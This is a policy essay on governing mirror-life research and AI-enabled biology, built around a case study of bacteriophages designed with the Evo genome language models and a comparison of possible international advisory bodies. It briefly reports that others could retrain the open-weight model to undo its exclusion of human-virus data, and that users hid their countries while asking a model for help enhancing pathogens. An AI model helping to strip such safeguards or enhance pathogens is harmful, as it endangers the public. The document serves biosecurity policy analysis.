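Their conclusion can hold even if the premises are quite doubtful. Suppose premises two to five each had only a one in four chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four were true would be 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent. For an organism that hardly anyone needs, that is still far too high a risk of a catastrophe affecting much of life on Earth. The sixth premise makes this judgement easy. If the organism could cure a common cancer, it would be much harder to give it up because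 of the same small probability.

The authors also had some credibility because a few of them were arguing against research they had wanted to do themselves, rather than a rival's research. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

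### From an article to a funding ban

Eleven of the authors became advisers to a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has helped organise the follow-up. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference with the Fund. The scientists and ethicists there concluded that mirror life had significant risks and limited benefits, and that nobody should create it. The organisers streamed the opening symposium to the public. Further meetings followed in Manchester in September 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026.

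Official bodies responded fairly quickly. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms. The Straits Times reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a short brief titled *Mirror Life*, described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

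None of these statements binds laboratories. The strongest measure so far is a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful, and the footnote adds creating mirror organisms to that category. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

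The policy came 19 months after the *Science* article, slightly less time than NIH took to issue its guidelines after the 1974 letter. The timing was not entirely due to the scientists, because a presidential order of May 2025 had already required officials to write a policy on gain-of-function research, and mirror life could be added to it. The ban covers only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

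Private funders matter for that reason. Particle News, a news aggregator and so a weak source, reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, and that the US National Science Foundation awarded two related grants in 2019, worth almost $4 million in total. If the few organisations likely to pay for such work refused, that could be nearly as effective as a law, at least while the work remains expensive.

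Outside the United States, preventing mirror life depends heavily on China, one of the main funders of early research on mirror biology. The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends open scientific collaboration with China and a firm American promise not to develop mirror life even if others seem to be trying. The July policy makes such collaboration harder because it bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the order behind it gives China as an example.

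These responses are not all separate confirmations of the danger. The Fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject, and Matthew Nicotra, one of the 38 authors, helped write the RAND report. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation, notes that public agencies paid for much of the early research, while recent efforts to raise the alarm have been associated with philanthropies concerned about human extinction. This doesn't make the warning wrong, but an international body that wanted an independent check would have to fund it from other sources.

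### The scientists who disagree

John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, has said that nearly everyone thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). He may be right, but scientists disagree much more about how likely the danger is than about whether to create mirror life.

Some think mirror life is too remote to worry about. In Cara's (2026) interviews for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, one expert took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, was more careful, saying that researchers were nowhere near a working organism and didn't know whether one would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions.

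Robinson's point about viability is a real objection to the second premise. The objection that the threat is distant is much weaker. Kalra and colleagues argue that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, so waiting until somebody comes close would risk acting too late. Restraint is also easier now, because few careers or companies yet depend on the work.

Other scientists want more evidence about how immune systems would respond to mirror cells. Participants at the September 2025 workshop in Washington disagreed widely on this, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The body might make antibodies to mirror proteins on the surface of a mirror cell, but according to National Academies material on the subject, nobody has done the experiments to test this.

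That gap could be partly closed without making an organism. Participants suggested testing how animals respond to individual mirror components, which can't reproduce. The results might weaken or strengthen the fourth premise, but they wouldn't settle how a whole organism would behave in soil or the sea. According to the notes of an expert meeting that the UK government held in January 2025, many of the risks of mirror life would not be understood "unless it comes into being". If so, some of the data that might justify lifting the limit could be obtained only by making a mirror organism, which would break the limit.

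The most practical disagreement is about related research on mirror molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly ignores them. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for concentrating on the dangers when the field also offers opportunities. A ban that stopped work on the molecules would give up real benefits, so it would be harder to justify than a ban on creating the whole organism.

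Scientists have not agreed on the stage at which research towards a mirror organism should stop. At the Washington workshop, one participant suggested that making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might be a red line. James Smith of the Fund wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Another participant thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The workshop's organisers stressed that none of these views was a consensus.

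The Singapore article proposes more scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. That would let most useful work continue, but it depends on noticing when a project has moved closer. Kalra and colleagues think there are few reliable early warning signs, so rules that adapt as the science develops would provide little protection. On this view, a fixed limit set fairly early is safer, although it would probably stop some harmless research too.

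More data may not end this argument. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, written by founding members of the US biosecurity advisory board, observes that informed people often can't agree in such disputes because they weigh risks and benefits differently. It suggests asking, among other questions, whether the research addresses a problem that must be solved to protect people from a significant threat. A mirror-image medicine might pass that test, but it is hard to see how a mirror bacterium could.

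### Whether AI-enabled biology fits the pattern

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has named both mirror life and AI tools that could help design biological threats as reasons for concern, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Scientists' requests for restraint on recombinant DNA and mirror life, however, had advantages that a similar request about AI-enabled biology would mostly lack.

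| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life in 2024 | AI-enabled biology in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small number of laboratories | A few laboratories could try, but none had succeeded | Researchers and companies in many countries |
| When the danger might arise | As soon as the experiments began | In a decade or more | Some forms now, others at an unknown date |
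| What those asking gave up | Their own planned experiments | For some, a long-term goal | Usually little of their main work |
| What stopping would cost | A delay to promising research | Little, if work on molecules continued | Medicines and research already in progress |

The second row shows that the two historical cases were less alike than people often suggest. Mirror life was years away, but Berg could have begun his experiment almost at once. The 1974 pause did, however, come before the first large biotechnology companies existed, so nobody had to give up a product.

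The first condition matters because the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one will ignore a request. Peer pressure worked in 1974 partly because the people involved knew one another. Developers in dozens of countries already make AI-enabled biological tools, and far more people use the tools than build them. AlphaFold has users in 190 countries, according to GESDA.

The benefits are also harder to give up. Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind told the Geneva meeting that her colleagues had consulted fifty scientists before sharing AlphaFold's results, and that they were convinced the benefits outweighed the risks. This was probably right for predicting protein structures. But the company was deciding about its own product, and no group of outside scientists could have made it wait.

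Researchers in AI-enabled biology have asked only modest restraint of one another. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but they did not have to stop designing anything. They also declared that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. The AIxBio Global Forum's signatories likewise called for safeguards rather than a halt.

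The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 had a wider agenda than the original. Its main themes included biological weapons, which the organisers had left out in 1975, and AI in biotechnology. Participants discussed how to govern AI's use in biology, but they did not ask colleagues to stop a defined class of AI work, as the 1974 letter had done for certain recombinant DNA experiments. The wider agenda answered the old criticism that the 1975 meeting was too narrow, but it also made a specific call for restraint harder to agree on, as that meeting's defenders had predicted.

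The US government also treats the two subjects differently. Its July 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but allows purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy also promises an interagency group to monitor developments in AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials did not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. However, the funding rules do apply to any proposal to make a dangerous agent that results from a computer-generated design.

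It makes sense to set the firm limit on laboratory work, because a scientist who pauses an experiment prevents its product from existing. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so any request for restraint would have to come before release, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

AI may also weaken the conditions that have made restraint on mirror life possible. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model, more capable than those then available, could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. In 2026, researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The cell wasn't fully alive, but the work shows that research that could enable mirror life continues after scientists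 have renounced creating it. If AI also reduced the skill needed, more groups would have to keep the promise not to create mirror life.

A general pause on AI-enabled biology therefore looks unrealistic, but scientists could still ask for limits on particular experiments. For example, they could ask laboratories not to build an AI-designed version of a virus that might cause a pandemic if the only purpose is to test the design. Few laboratories could do this safely, and the limit would leave most medical uses of AI unaffected. The request would be most persuasive coming from the people best able to do the experiment.

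## The design choices tested on one case

Scientists have already built AI-designed viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. On 17 September 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* as a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review. The viruses endangered nobody, the team took precautions, and most of the evidence is public. This should have been an easy case for an international expert body, and a body that would have struggled with it would probably do worse with a dangerous virus.

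### What the team claimed

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, and scientists hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), published in its peer-reviewed version in *Science* on 6 August 2026, describes phages designed with Evo 1 and Evo 2, two language models that learn from DNA. The models produced thousands of candidate genomes, with a well-studied natural phage as the template. The team made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that resisted the template phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

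The team describes this as the first generative design of complete genomes. How much the AI contributed is less clear. Only about one in 19 of the tested designs worked, and the team had already used other software to discard most of the candidates. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, praised the laboratory work but complained that the team had not compared its models with explicit baselines. Without that comparison, readers couldn't tell how well a simpler method would have done.

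Earlier in 2025 the US National Academies had said that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Whether the preprint refuted that depends on what "from scratch" means. Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford group, says in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that the model wrote each genome in a single pass and that the team "didn't add anything". But the team gave the model a template, and Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the new phages are more than 90 per cent similar to certain existing ones. An expert body could have explained this ambiguity to governments in a page.

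### Precautions and outside judgements

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of its training data. King and colleagues say that earlier tests showed this exclusion worked on the original model. They also chose a harmless host bacterium, followed the safety rules for such experiments and took some extra precautions.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote a commentary for the same issue of *Science*. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they called the data exclusion "commendable" but thought other people could partly undo it. They said it was an open question how easily this could be done. Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so other people can retrain it.

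Hie defends the open release, arguing that it speeds up useful research. He also argues that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He may well be right about today's attackers, but a smaller danger still adds to the total. The BMJ Group opinion article *Developments in AI designed viruses* also holds that researchers must do such work in the open.

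CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes Inglesby and Hanke's view that generating genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants "should not be pursued". Testbiotech, the campaign group that published *AI-designed viruses created for the first time*, had wanted legal measures while the study was still a preprint. These critics worried about what might come next rather than about the 16 phages.

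### Who could have done what, and when

Nobody has published an account of what each international body knew about the study. The answers below are inferences from the bodies' rules and calendars, except where they cite a source.

Before release, the team and its institutions knew about the work. Some of its funders, who included the US National Science Foundation, probably did too. If an outside company made the DNA, it also had the sequences. No international body had a right to see any of this, so such a body could have advised the team only if invited. An ethics committee might not have had a role either. Rai reports in *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research* that WHO warned in September 2026 that some AI research falls outside ethics review because it involves no human participants.

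The team and its funders could have acted, for instance by paying outsiders to test the data exclusion. But the Arc Institute had made Evo 2 public in February 2025, seven months before the preprint. A body that began its work when the preprint appeared would have been too late to advise against releasing the model.

Within the first week, anyone could read the preprint, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* had explained it to the public. By early October, Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* had discussed whether existing biosecurity measures were adequate. Officials needed an explanation of what the result did and didn't show, but no international body was responsible for providing one. WHO's advisory group could have advised WHO. The UN's AI panel had formally existed for three weeks and had no members. Other model developers were best placed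 to act, as they could have copied the data exclusion, but no emergency measures were needed.

In December 2025, three months after the preprint, diplomats met in Geneva for the BWC talks with a recent example of AI-enabled biology but no science body to brief them on it. The team still held most of the underlying data, though a journal's referees can ask for more than a preprint contains. This was probably the best time for advice, because US officials were still writing both their policy on dangerous research and their rules for DNA suppliers, and a clear finding could have influenced both.

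By September 2026, nearly everyone concerned knew about the work. In February, researchers had proposed limits on a narrow band of pathogen data. One of them, Jassi Pannu, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern wasn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The US policy on dangerous research, released in July, did not restrict most purely computational design. InnovateBio's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence* reports that Hanke pointed to a recent National Institutes of Health policy that prohibits some experiments.

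On 17 August, 11 days after the *Science* paper, the chair of the BWC talks cited reports of AI-designed viruses. CBW Events doesn't record him naming a study, so the link to that paper is inferred from the date and his description. He warned that a gap might open between these capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. He had no experts he could ask to assess the problem.

Meanwhile, the need for advice was growing. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The US administration's biodefence team had dwindled and its new safeguards were late, according to a *Washington Post* summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

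In September 2030, five years after the preprint, a body could check which early judgements had been right. Hie told Stanford University that he was looking at longer and more complex DNA, possibly including small bacterial genomes, so there should be results to compare with the forecasts. BWC members will then be between the 2027 and 2032 Review Conferences. The chair warned in August that some decisions might have to wait until 2032 if the 2027 conference can't put them into effect immediately.

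### Reporting cycles

The table shows when each body first had, or would have, a regular opportunity to report on the preprint, whether or not the body used it. The delays run from 17 September 2025. The dates for the BWC body and the climate panel's timetable are hypothetical.

| Body | Normal cycle | First opportunity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with short updates | October 2025 update | About 1 month |
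| WHO's advisory group on dual-use research | No fixed cycle | February 2026, in questions and answers that did not mention AI | About 5 months |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Two technology scans published in 2026 | Spring 2026 scan | 6 to 8 months |
| UN panel on AI | Yearly, with optional briefs | July 2026 report | About 9 months |
| Proposed BWC science body | Yearly, with a five-year compilation | December 2028 at the earliest | 39 months |
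| A panel on the climate panel's timetable | About four years from outline to report | August 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Roughly yearly | None, because viruses are outside its remit | Not applicable |

The right response time depends on when someone has to decide. Journalists and officials wanted an explanation within days, and the US policies took another ten months or more. A reasonable requirement would be a short note within three weeks, a fuller assessment within three months and a yearly check on whether either needs correcting. None of these deadlines would have helped with the release of Evo 2, because advice was needed before February 2025.

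A body that publishes quickly has to rely on work that referees haven't checked. Waiting would have gained little in this case, because the preprint and the *Science* paper published nearly 11 months later both reported 16 working phages. Other preprints will be less reliable. Suppose that one alarming preprint in five (an invented figure) turns out to be seriously wrong. A body that wrote ten notes a year, and accepted the preprint's main claim in each, would have an 89 per cent chance each year of getting at least one wrong. Its founder should therefore plan for public corrections from the start.

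A serious objection to putting so much weight on speed is that US lawmakers seemed to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before acting, as Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American. If she is right, a note in October 2025 would have changed nothing in Congress. But executive agencies issued two relevant policies in 2026 without waiting for a disaster, so a fast body should probably write for those agencies first.

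### The other choices a founder faces

The trade-offs below are inferences from the phage case, except where a source is named.

A body that covered only risks would work faster and need fewer specialists, but it would have described these phages without the main reason for making them, which is to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Those infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to official figures cited in Scientific American. A body that also covered benefits would give governments a more useful answer, although companies and researchers would then have a reason to lobby it.

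The host affects a body's reach and speed. When NTI compared possible models for the AIxBio Global Forum, it noted that IBBIS, an independent foundation, might have limited reach without official ties to the UN. The Global Partnership on AI, which sits within the OECD, had a globally representative membership but didn't put its recommendations into practice. A founder could choose an independent host and negotiate a standing invitation to brief BWC members. The invitation would give the body an audience, but governments could withdraw it.

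A group assessing this case would need people who understand phages, genome models, DNA synthesis, resistant infections, biosecurity and government policy. Two people for each subject would make a group of 12, so that one could cover if the other had a conflict of interest. A larger group would represent more countries but take longer to agree on a draft.

Selecting experts is harder because the field is small. Scientific American quoted staff from Sentinel Bio and IBBIS, which had both endorsed INHR's recommendations, and Filippa Lentzos, a former member of WHO's advisory group. They are sensible people to ask, but a founder who appointed experts quickly would tend to choose the same few again. An open call would take months but would bring in people the organisers didn't already know.

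The best decision rule depends on the question. Under a consensus rule, experts could probably have agreed that the 16 phages posed no direct danger to people, but they would not have agreed on whether Evo 2 should be open. A majority vote, with the dissenters' reasons attached, would produce an answer on time, but governments that preferred the minority view could ignore that answer more easily than one reached by consensus.

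A body could have done nearly all of this work without restricted evidence. The exception is measuring how easily someone could undo the data exclusion. Nobody could safely test this with dangerous viruses, and even a safer test might produce results that should not be published. The body could ask a national laboratory to run a test with harmless substitutes and publish only the overall answer. Outsiders would have to trust the laboratory, as they do under any managed-access scheme.

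Officials are more likely to read a two-page note than a long report, but a note can't fill basic scientific gaps. Berke told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses will develop, or of how training data translate into what a model can do. A 200-page report on these questions in 2025 would have had little evidence to draw on, so a list of experiments to fund would have been more useful.

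Finally, working quickly would require funding, because part-time volunteers can't reliably set aside their other work for three weeks. Five staff at a guessed $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year. Paying 12 members $1,000 a day for 15 days would add $180,000, and an office, travel and legal advice might bring the total to $1.2 million. An endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would have to be $30 million to cover this. Annual grants would be much easier to raise but would leave the body dependent on its donors.

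### Two charters

Both of these charters are invented. The small group is built for speed, and the large panel for acceptance by governments.

| Term | Small standing group | Large government panel |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Risks and benefits of particular results | Risks and benefits across the field |
| Host | An independent foundation | A UN agency |
| Members | 12, from an open call | 60, whom governments appoint |
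| Decision rule | Majority vote, with dissents | Consensus |
| Restricted evidence | Up to three members, one case at a time | None |
| Output | Two-page notes and corrections | An annual report |
| Response time | 21 days | A year after governments approve a topic |
| Staff and money | Five staff and an endowment | Ten staff and government contributions |

The small group's charter would have required a note on the preprint by 8 October 2025. In it, the group could have told governments that the phages infect only bacteria, that the study didn't show AI could design a human virus, and that nobody knew how easily people could undo the data exclusion. The group could also have advised developers to leave sensitive viruses out of their training data and funders to test whether that works. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* identified several points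 where people could reduce the risk, from AI models to DNA screening and outbreak surveillance. The group could have produced a similar list ten months earlier.

The small group fails after it publishes its note, because no government appointed its members and so none has to explain ignoring them. Officials in Beijing or Moscow could dismiss the note as the opinion of a Western foundation. Publishing might also draw attention to a worrying result that few people had noticed, so the group would sometimes have to brief the relevant agencies privately or say nothing.

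The large panel would have started much later. If governments had approved the topic at an annual meeting in December 2025, which is optimistic, and the panel had reported a year later, its report would have come out 15 months after the preprint. By then, both US policies would have come out and the model would have been public for 22 months.

Consensus would probably also have left the report rather bland. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC talks told delegates that AI and biology were creating new security challenges while "opening important opportunities for scientific and medical progress". Sixty government appointees could agree on that sentence, but it wouldn't help a funder decide what to do. However, if the appointees did agree on something specific, such as a common definition of sensitive viral data, governments would find it much harder to dismiss than anything the small group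 wrote.

Joining the two would help if the large panel could comment on the small group's notes but couldn't edit or delay them. The panel could then have discussed the October note at its December 2025 meeting, three months after the preprint instead of 15. Responding to that note would also have been easier than writing its own. Governments could ask the small group for notes on subjects it had overlooked, especially in countries where its members had few contacts.

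Under the joint arrangement, the small group might soften its notes to avoid a public rebuke, and cautious officials might wait for the panel's comments before acting. Keeping the group's endowment out of the panel's control would help with the first problem. Requiring recipients to reply to the original note within 60 days would help with the second, if they agreed to this beforehand.

Joining them would still not have given anyone a say before Evo 2 came out. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio told Scientific American that developers of such models often lack official guidance and that "we're running on a lot of goodwill". A funder could change this by giving grants for powerful biological models only to developers who agree to consult the small group in confidence. The developers could reject the advice, but they would have to tell the funder why before releasing the model.
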